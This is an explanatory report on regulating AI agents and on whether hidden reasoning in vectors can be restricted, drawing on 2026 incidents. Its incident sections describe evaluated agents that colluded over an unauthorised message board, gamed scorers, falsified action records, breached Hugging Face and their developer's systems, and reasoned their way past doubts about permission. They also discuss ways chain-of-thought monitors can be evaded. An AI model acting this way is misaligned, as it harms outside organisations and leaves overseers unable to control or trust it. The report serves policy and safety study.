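# Regulating AI agents built on foundation models, and whether their hidden reasoning can be restricted

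## AI agents, written reasoning and hidden reasoning

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. An AI agent is a foundation model that runs in a loop with software tools, planning and acting over many steps with little supervision. Agents write software, search the web and operate computer systems, and legislators have begun regulating the companies that build them. Part of the debate is about how the models reason. Today's most capable models work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning, and people can read that text to see what a model is about to do. Some newer designs would let a model reason at length in numbers that nobody can read. Whether a law or an agreement could stop developers from building such models, and whether that would make agents safer, depends on how the models work inside.

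### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces a likely continuation. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in an ordinary program that supplies a task and a list of tools, such as a browser or a command line. When the model's output contains a request to run a command, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the output marks the task as finished or the loop reaches a limit.

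Memory usually works through text as well. A model can take in only a limited amount at once, so on a long task the program has it summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, or saves notes to a file. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Redwood Research, counts all of this as one "AI system". A swarm of agents exchanging messages is also one system, but the people and computers an agent deals with are outside it. Storing memory as text is only current engineering practice, though. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute that draws on 25 expert interviews, warns that future systems may store memories as vectors, which are lists of numbers with no direct translation into words.

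Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the model better at long tasks. The model makes many attempts, a grader scores the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make successful behaviour more likely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes a useful side effect of scoring only the final result. Nothing then directly pushes the working text to look helpful or harmless, so it can contain things that training would have discouraged in a final answer, such as a plan to cheat.

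### What one forward pass can do

Nearly all frontier models are transformers. A forward pass is one run of a transformer from input to output, and it normally produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design. The network turns each input token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. After the final layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one as the next token.

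Each layer does a vast amount of arithmetic in parallel, but the layers run one after another, and the developer fixes their number when designing the model. A forward pass is therefore good at problems that split into parts and poor at problems where each step needs the result of the one before, such as working out where a card ends up after a thousand successive shuffles.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, if it answers immediately, can compute only functions in a class called AC⁰, which are those that logic circuits can compute with a depth that stays constant as the input grows. If the same transformer first writes *T* intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer is still limited to AC⁰.

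They also trained transformers on four tasks. One, addition modulo a fixed number, can run in parallel and needs little depth. Theorists believe the other three need serial work: composing permutations (the card shuffles), squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a logic circuit. The models either needed great depth or failed without written steps, but succeeded with them once their depth passed a small threshold.

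The theorems describe what some setting of the network's weights could compute as inputs grow without limit. They do not establish how hard a problem a real model can solve in one pass, and the claim that certain tasks need serial work rests partly on unproved conjectures. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an older test of Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, whose success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain. This result is consistent with the theory, but Codex wrote its programs over many passes, so the test does not show what a model can do in a single pass.

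The limit matters for agents in particular because it seems to cover planning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites an old result about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of choosing actions whose consequences unfold over time. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve that planning problem in general, so a network of limited depth should struggle to do much planning within a single pass.

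### The chain of thought as a record

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes to itself while working on a problem. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to a scratchpad, where the model writes down the result of each step and reads it back as input for the next. In a standard transformer, information can travel from the later layers back to the earlier ones only through this text, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it at some point.

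The architecture requires the model to write something, but not necessarily something people can understand. Korbak and colleagues attribute the text's readability to pretraining, in which the network learns to predict human text and so tends to use words roughly as people do. Later training could erode that tendency.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing or intends from its reasoning and actions. The overseer is often another model, which reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious passages so that the developer can block an action or look more closely. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models have written phrases as plain as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. They explain that models need to write out their reasoning to complete hard tasks, and tend to do so on easier tasks even when they don't need to. A monitor that depends on this tendency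 could fail if the model stopped writing its reasoning out. Even on hard tasks, the written reasoning may leave out the harmful part.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list the conditions needed for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must produce a chain of thought and need it for complex reasoning. People must be able to read it, and it must reflect the computation the model actually performed. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must add something beyond watching the model's actions. Even if most of these conditions hold, harmful behaviour could still go unnoticed.

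### A million steps, readable or hidden

If a model with 100 layers writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, each token requires one forward pass through the 100 layers in sequence, and each new token feeds into the next pass. A single chain of dependent computation can therefore run for up to 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 layer-steps, but it produces a readable token about every 100 steps.

In a standard transformer, a long computation cannot bypass the text by travelling through the internal vectors from earlier tokens. Later passes do use those vectors, but attention only carries information upwards through the layers. Layer 60 of a later pass can use what layer 59 produced for an earlier token, but layer 1 cannot. In a 100-layer model, every such path reaches the top within 100 layers, and information can return to the bottom only as a token.

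If the developer changes the loop so that the model passes its final vector back to itself instead of a token, all million layer-steps could run without producing readable text in between. For designs of this kind, Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Sheffield and colleagues also multiply layers by reasoning steps, but both papers replace the rough count of layers with a formal measure.

One million is the maximum length of the chain. A model may use a much shorter one, and most of the work in any pass is parallel. The calculation also assumes that nobody can decode the vectors, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether researchers might translate some of them back into words.

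### Three ways for reasoning to become hidden

The example involves a change to the model's architecture. Researchers call reasoning in vectors latent reasoning, or "neuralese". It appeals to developers because vectors can hold far more information than text. In one example model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, the vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so each token carries at most about 17 bits. The same model's internal vectors hold 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token, are an example of a milder change. Hidden computation can also build up across sessions, with no fixed bound, if agents save vectors and reload them later.

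*On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post accompanying *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, rates a move to reasoning in vectors as the most concerning route, because models' internal states are still very hard to interpret. Davies and Bearman found no frontier model with a confirmed latent-reasoning design as of October 2026. The experts Taylor's team interviewed disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

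Training can also make written reasoning less reliable, even if the architecture stays the same. If a developer rewards reasoning for looking safe or being short, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating part. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. Developers can also change the reasoning unintentionally. The same network weights produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to please people can alter the reasoning too, and heavy reinforcement learning may pull the text away from ordinary English. Davies and Bearman mention an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because readers could not follow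 the original. Text that reads normally but carries a second message in its choice of words is even harder to monitor.

The remaining route is growth in what a model can do in one pass. A stronger model may solve in one pass a problem that an earlier one had to write out, which makes its chain of thought optional for that problem. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as this ability grows. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, lists continued scaling among the things that may weaken monitorability. Adding layers can increase the ability, but a model can also gain it at the same depth by learning to use its layers better. Some researchers have deliberately trained models to do several written steps in a single pass, and Sheffield and colleagues note that this does not change the formal depth.

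Of these, developers directly choose only the architecture, since an engineer has to decide before training whether a token or a vector goes back into the network. They control the written text only partly, because reinforcement learning may change the language even if a company declines to reward reasoning for looking good. Growth in one-pass ability is mostly a by-product of making models better at everything, so a rule against it would come close to prohibiting general improvement. Architecture is therefore the clearest target for a restriction on hidden reasoning, though the other routes would stay open.

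### Where rules apply and what kinds there are

A rule can apply at several stages of a model's life. At the design stage, it can govern the architecture. The measure that Sheffield and colleagues propose requires only the architecture, the training recipe and the planned configuration, so a company could calculate it before spending anything on training. A rule could also require checks during training. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

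The next stage is internal deployment, when a company uses a model for its own work before or without releasing it. A rule that starts at release doesn't cover this stage, but California's SB 53 does. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, the law requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from internal use. At release, a rule can set conditions for offering the model to customers. Once the model is in use, rules can cover monitoring, permitted purposes and the investigation of incidents.

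The kinds of rule differ in how much they leave to the developer:

- Disclosure obliges a developer to report specified facts to the public or to a regulator.
- An audit gives an independent party enough access to check what the developer reports.
- A licence requirement forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model above some threshold, until an authority grants permission.
- A prohibition bans a design, a practice or a use outright.
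- A shutdown power lets an authority order a developer to stop training or running a system.
- Liability makes those responsible pay for harm after it has happened, and mostly leaves the choice of precautions to them.

Lighter forms of regulation have already been proposed for hidden reasoning. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would have companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much latent reasoning their designs allow. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to see both the raw chains of thought and the relevant details of the architecture. Developers have already done part of this by sharing internal models and their raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit evaluator, in a pilot risk assessment. However, architectural details are commercially sensitive, and raw reasoning can help a competitor train its own model.

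Stricter rules require more capable institutions. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. The strongest criticisms in the accompanying brief, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, are of licensing, which would need a dedicated agency and clear eligibility criteria or standards for testing models before they reach the market. Setting these up could take years. According to the brief, licences could also burden smaller developers most and leave the market to a few rich companies, and many of the same concerns apply to the milder rules.

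## The 2026 incidents in which agents reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it, and OpenAI took more than a week to recognise the agents as its own. Most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, including doubts about whether they had permission. Many of the kinds of rule described above would not have applied to this incident.

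### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to the main independent account, by two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents from 7 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

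Many of the agents had a task they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages. Others found the messages and replied. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents used the service to send more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones.

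The agents mostly worked on ways to fool the program that would score them. Some looked for clues on outside systems, and on 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that were already exposed on the internet. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed. OpenAI's technical report puts the main compromise between 11 and 13 July, when agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

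None of this could have improved their scores. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. They had also read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got those answers, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and on 13 July it locked out the agents that were still running. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know whose model the system used. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, asking whether the breach had affected its data.

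By then the agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. This was nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face's public notice. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

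### Warnings before the attack

Agents in training at OpenAI began leaving each other messages in the package service on 12 May. Two weeks later, agents got onto the internet despite restrictions, and some used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI has no evidence that this earlier activity led to the July attack, but agents were already reaching an outside company's systems during training.

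A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the activity to agents using the message board, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked out the package service. OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders responsible for the response did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new board running the next day.

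A rule that only required developers to monitor their agents would therefore have achieved little in June, when OpenAI had an alert and knew its cause. The rule would also need to specify who must be told about an alert and when they must stop the run. OpenAI has since adopted a similar policy. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

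### Who investigated the causes

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating to earn reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It traces some of this to training. In one example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often over the course of one of the main model's training runs. It also thinks that training models to work in teams taught them to look for other agents even when they were not allowed to communicate.

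Wijk and colleagues support parts of this account. They found that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, and that agents working together did things they probably could not have done alone. However, their agreement with OpenAI ruled out examining how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or whether the planned fixes would help. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any important redactions. The explanation of how training contributed therefore relies on OpenAI's own analysis.

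METR wants independent investigators to also examine root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The investigators in this case had six days on site, by invitation. An audit rule would have to guarantee investigators this kind of access for longer.

### Readable reasoning that nobody was reading

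In their chains of thought, the agents often stated bluntly what they were doing. One agent considering the attack on Hugging Face wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and carried on. Others refused to take part after reading the message board, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in.

The written reasoning was also valuable because the agents had learned to falsify records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, all in what looked like small tests. The agents openly discussed the falsification in their chains of thought and showed little interest in disguising that reasoning. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two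 findings are hard to reconcile, since Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had given them.

OpenAI already used models to monitor the chains of thought in many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the July evaluations. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how explicit the reasoning was, but OpenAI improved the monitors knowing what had happened, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded to it differently than they did to the one in June.

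Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, more text than people could have read, so Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models to analyse them. Their AI assistants made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Monitors also need protection from the agents. According to Axios, the agents that got into OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

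OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its more capable Astra-class models, the requirement applies whenever they use tools. A regulator could turn this into a general rule fairly easily, because OpenAI has specified which models and activities it covers. At present it is company policy, which OpenAI can change. The company is expanding its use of graders that reward agents for how they complete a task, which could undermine the monitoring if the graders also score the written reasoning.

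### Breaches in tests by Anthropic and the UK government

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The outside firm Irregular had supplied the test environment. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

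These breaches also happened during evaluation, and Claude's readable reasoning showed how each model interpreted its situation. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published one, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real.

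Nobody was monitoring the test logs in real time. The first incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July. It managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives objected that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The records were good enough to reveal them, though, since Anthropic found all three incidents within two days once it looked.

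Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a government test. As in the other tests, Mythos 5 was running without its usual cyber safeguards, but this time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### What a rule would have had to cover

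A duty that begins at public release would not have covered most of this activity. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, but OpenAI was testing it without the safeguards that customers get. The May activity occurred during training, and Anthropic's cases during evaluations.

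Extending a rule to internal deployment might not be enough either. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model, and they used it for research. A company could argue that testing such a model does not count as deploying it, unless the law explicitly covers training and evaluation. The law would also need to specify who is responsible when an outside firm or a government body runs the test.

Both companies slowed down after the incidents. OpenAI shut down the research model in late July. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. The companies themselves decided what to pause and for how long. A regulator with shutdown powers could have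 made those decisions instead, but only if it knew about the problem, and OpenAI itself did not know until 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Were these ordinary security failures?

There is a reasonable case that these incidents don't call for special rules about AI. Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour fits their developers' intentions. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, points to gaps in monitoring and governance and missed warnings. Security teams have dealt with shared passwords, poorly isolated networks and ignored alerts for decades. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that its normal product instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to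 attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

Existing law also applies to some extent. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and other state attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents. Such investigations can establish responsibility and give companies a reason to take more care, but they start after the damage has occurred.

Better configuration would very likely have prevented Anthropic's three breaches, because the models used a connection that should have been closed. It might not have been enough at OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox before the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The UK case is the hardest to explain as a configuration failure, because Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet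 access and still took actions that nobody had authorised.

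## Proposals to license, cap or prohibit agents

After the July attack, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves which training runs to pause and when to restart them. Several researchers, and more recently OpenAI, have proposed rules that would take effect earlier, before an agent starts work or even before its developer has finished training it. Each rule must be based on something measurable, which could be the computing power that goes into a model, the number of actions an agent takes on its own, signals inside the network, or the developer's own evidence that a training run is safe.

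To compare these proposals, suppose a developer takes an existing foundation model, trains it further on long software tasks with reinforcement learning, and sells the result as a coding agent. At 6 p.m. on Friday, a customer gives the agent a task and the passwords to the customer's servers, and nobody checks on it for 40 hours. If the agent issues a command every 30 seconds, it will issue 4,800 in that time.

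### Prohibiting agents that nobody can test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the most restrictive proposal. The article, published in *Science*, has the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among its co-authors. It deals with long-term planning agents, which are systems that can pursue a goal strategically over long periods. Interrupting such an agent or changing its instructions would interfere with its goal, so an agent that plans well enough has an incentive to deceive the people in charge and to remove their control if it can.

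Cohen and colleagues do not think tests can rule out an agent escaping human control. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that a tester would have to give the agent an opportunity to escape. If the opportunity is real, the agent could escape and do damage during the test. If it is fake, a capable agent may recognise this and behave well until someone deploys it, so a dangerous agent could produce the same test results as a safe one.

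Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" agents of this kind, and they want stringent controls on the resources needed to build them. Developers would have to report to a regulator, which would also control production. A proposed federal ban on superintelligence would also prohibit a system before anyone builds it.

The regulator's hardest task would be deciding what counts as "sufficiently capable". Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that Cohen and colleagues would treat a system as dangerous if it was developed with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. They don't say how much is enough, and the only specific criterion they suggest is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

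Whether the 40-hour coding agent was legal would therefore depend largely on its foundation model. If the model exceeded the limit, no evidence could make the agent legal, because the prohibition rests on the argument that no test result would be good enough. The prohibition would not apply to an agent whose model was below the limit, however many servers the agent could reach.

Some recent evidence supports the claim about testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. But the episode also supports the main argument against a prohibition, that developers learn to make agents safe by using them carefully. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.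 Cohen and colleagues could fairly answer that this works only for failures that a model doesn't hide and that people can recover from.

Readable reasoning weakens their argument somewhat. A tester who sees only behaviour cannot tell whether an agent is behaving well because it suspects a test, but the suspicion may appear in the agent's chain of thought, as it did in Mythos 5's during Anthropic's tests. If developers move to reasoning that nobody can read, testers lose this evidence, and the case for a prohibition becomes stronger.

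### Compute as a trigger

An advantage of using training compute as a trigger is that a regulator can ask about it before training starts, because developers have to plan and pay for it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of adjustable weights in the network and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Osogami applies this rule to Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. This gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, above the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities".

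Osogami, a researcher at IBM, accepts that training compute predicts the abilities of most existing language models fairly well, because they share the transformer design and differ mainly in size and data. However, he considers thresholds such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations arbitrary. A fixed threshold also goes out of date when new techniques produce the same ability with less compute.

His main complaint is that much of an agent's reasoning ability now comes from inference compute, the computing a model does while in use. The 40-hour agent and a chatbot that answers in two seconds could run on the same neural network, and a rule based on training compute would treat them identically. Further reinforcement learning would add to the training compute, but that figure would still not show how long the agent works or which servers it can access.

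Osogami doesn't think regulators should simply switch to inference compute, and he gives four reasons:

- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relationship varies with the task, the model and the search method.
- Many copies of an agent can work on the same problem. If each searches at random, more copies make it more likely that one of them finds a dangerous loophole, even if each copy stays within its own limit.
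- Nobody has settled what counts as one run, since an agent can save its results and another agent can continue from them.
- An agent can keep learning. Once it has found a good sequence of steps by long search, a developer can train the network to produce the whole sequence at once, and the inference cost largely disappears.

The July attack illustrates the middle two problems. The agents pooled their work, so limiting each one's compute would not have limited what they did together. The coding agent's developer could get around a limit even more simply by ending the run every hour and starting a new one from a written summary. The last problem matters for hidden reasoning because it involves work moving from a readable search into a single pass.

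Training compute still seems useful for deciding which companies a regulator should watch, but it is a poor guide to how much freedom a particular agent should have. Osogami would keep it as one part of a wider system.

### Capping the actions an agent takes alone

As an alternative, Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in. He argues that regulators cannot list every state of the world that might lead to catastrophe, and that agents cannot observe the whole world but can observe their own actions. A developer can also leave obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, out of an agent's design. Even if each remaining action is harmless, a carefully chosen sequence of thousands or millions of them might not be.

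In its simplest form, the rule would let an agent take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk. After *T* actions, the agent would have to stop or continue under close human supervision. If several agents pass work to one another, the regulator would count their actions together.

Before deployment, the developer or the customer would submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit and the method for counting towards it, and evidence that shorter runs are safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. If the coding agent's developer had good evidence for runs of 1,000 commands, the limit would be 1,001. The agent would reach it after about eight hours and twenty minutes, in the early hours of Saturday, and someone would have to be awake to supervise the rest of the run. Raising the limit to 4,800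 one command at a time would take another 3,799 approvals, so in practice a regulator would have to allow larger increases.

Osogami writes that an agent is not ready for deployment if its possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe. A command line will run almost any program, so on a strict reading the regulator would have to refuse the coding agent. If the regulator instead counted each command as one action, the developer could have the agent put a thousand operations into a script and run them all as a single action. Osogami expects developers to define actions sensibly because they want useful agents, but a developer who wants a longer run also has a reason to define them broadly.

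A better count would cover the requests that reach the customer's servers, whether they come from typed commands or from scripts. Osogami makes a similar proposal, to count only actions with real effects outside the agent. He also suggests that agents could track their own actions and shut down at the limit, but some of OpenAI's agents falsified such records, so the servers should keep the count instead.

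A cap that counts only outside effects would limit how often an agent acts, but not how much hidden reasoning goes into each action. Osogami mentions generating tokens and updating internal states as examples of steps that may be too small to count. If they aren't counted, the agent could spend an hour planning in unreadable vectors between two commands without using any of its allowance.

The more basic problem is that safe behavior in short runs may not predict safe behavior in longer ones. Osogami himself warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a predetermined date, in which case a thousand safe actions before then would be no evidence about the next thousand. He describes the proposal as a baseline for further research and says it is meant to slow the growth of autonomy. Even when the evidence is misleading, the cap guarantees a regular human check, which has some value if the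 person can work out what the last thousand commands did. The cap would do less against groups of agents that start cooperating by chance, which is much how the July message board began. Osogami says he has no solution for that case.

Economists have compared licensing AI agents to occupational licensing, under which people may practise medicine or law only after passing an examination, and can lose their licence for misconduct. The comparison fits Osogami's scheme fairly well. A licence defines what a nurse may do, much as an approved list of actions would for an agent, and in both cases trainees work under supervision until they have a good record. Occupational licensing can also keep out competitors and raise prices, which suggests that licensing agents could do the same.

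The analogy fails in other ways. A medical board assumes that a candidate who does well in the examination will behave similarly at work, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that this is true of capable agents. A licensed doctor is also one person, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent and update its network every month. The regulator would have to decide which updates require a new licence.

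### Measuring agency inside the network

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose regulating agency separately from intelligence. They argue that existing tests of agents mix the two, because completing a long task takes both problem-solving ability and a tendency to keep going without further instructions. On their account, a highly intelligent system could have little agency if it waits for instructions after every answer.

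They divide agency into three parts. Preference rigidity is how consistent a system's preferences are across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking people for clarification. Goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail.

To measure these traits, a developer would train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a network's internal vectors. The developer would run the model through scenarios with, for example, high and low persistence, and find the direction in the vectors that corresponds to the difference. Software could then change the trait while the model runs by replacing an internal vector *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is that direction and *α* sets the strength of the change. A second probe would measure the result, and a controller would adjust *α* until the measurement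 matched a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders".

Regulators could require developers to test agents under adversarial conditions before deployment, and could set different limits on the scores for different industries. Insurers could charge more for agents with high scores. For the most serious risks, Boddy and Joseph propose a ceiling beyond which further development or deployment would be illegal, similar to the compute caps in some draft international agreements.

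The 40-hour agent would probably score high on independent operation and goal persistence, since it has to work all weekend without asking for help. Its developer would have to give the regulator test results showing that the agent stays within the limit for systems with server access, even when testers try to make it exceed that limit. The regulator would have to set the limit, and a low one for independence might make the product pointless, because the agent would keep stopping to ask questions when no one was at work to answer them.

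Boddy and Joseph offer no measurements to show that their method works. It builds on a 2024 experiment by Chen and others, in which probes identified and changed a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A model's representation of its user is quite different from its own tendency to persist for 40 hours. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the approach needs testing on different kinds of agents, and don't claim their three dimensions are sufficient.

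Looking inside the network makes sense because a deceptive agent can control what it writes and does in a test but should find it harder to control its internal signals. Probes also don't need readable text, so they might still work on models that reason in vectors. Reading internal signals on a large scale is already practical for at least one company. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses classifiers that check internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The whole monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. However, the classifiers look for signs of trouble and do not score an agent's independence.

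Developers could easily design around even an accurate probe, because it examines only the network, while an ordinary program controls when the network runs. A developer could use a network with very low goal persistence and write a program that restarts it every time it gives up. The probe would then measure low agency in a product that can work all weekend. The developer also controls the sliders and could turn them up after the test. A regulator would therefore need to inspect the complete product as customers use it and have continuing access to the network's internals.

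### Requiring a safety case before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers could use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) applied the idea to training. It states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

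According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, and track whether models recognise that someone is testing them, with thresholds that block further progress. They would also attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, keep unalterable records of agents' actions, and use live monitoring that can automatically pause a run. OpenAI also wants to prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning.

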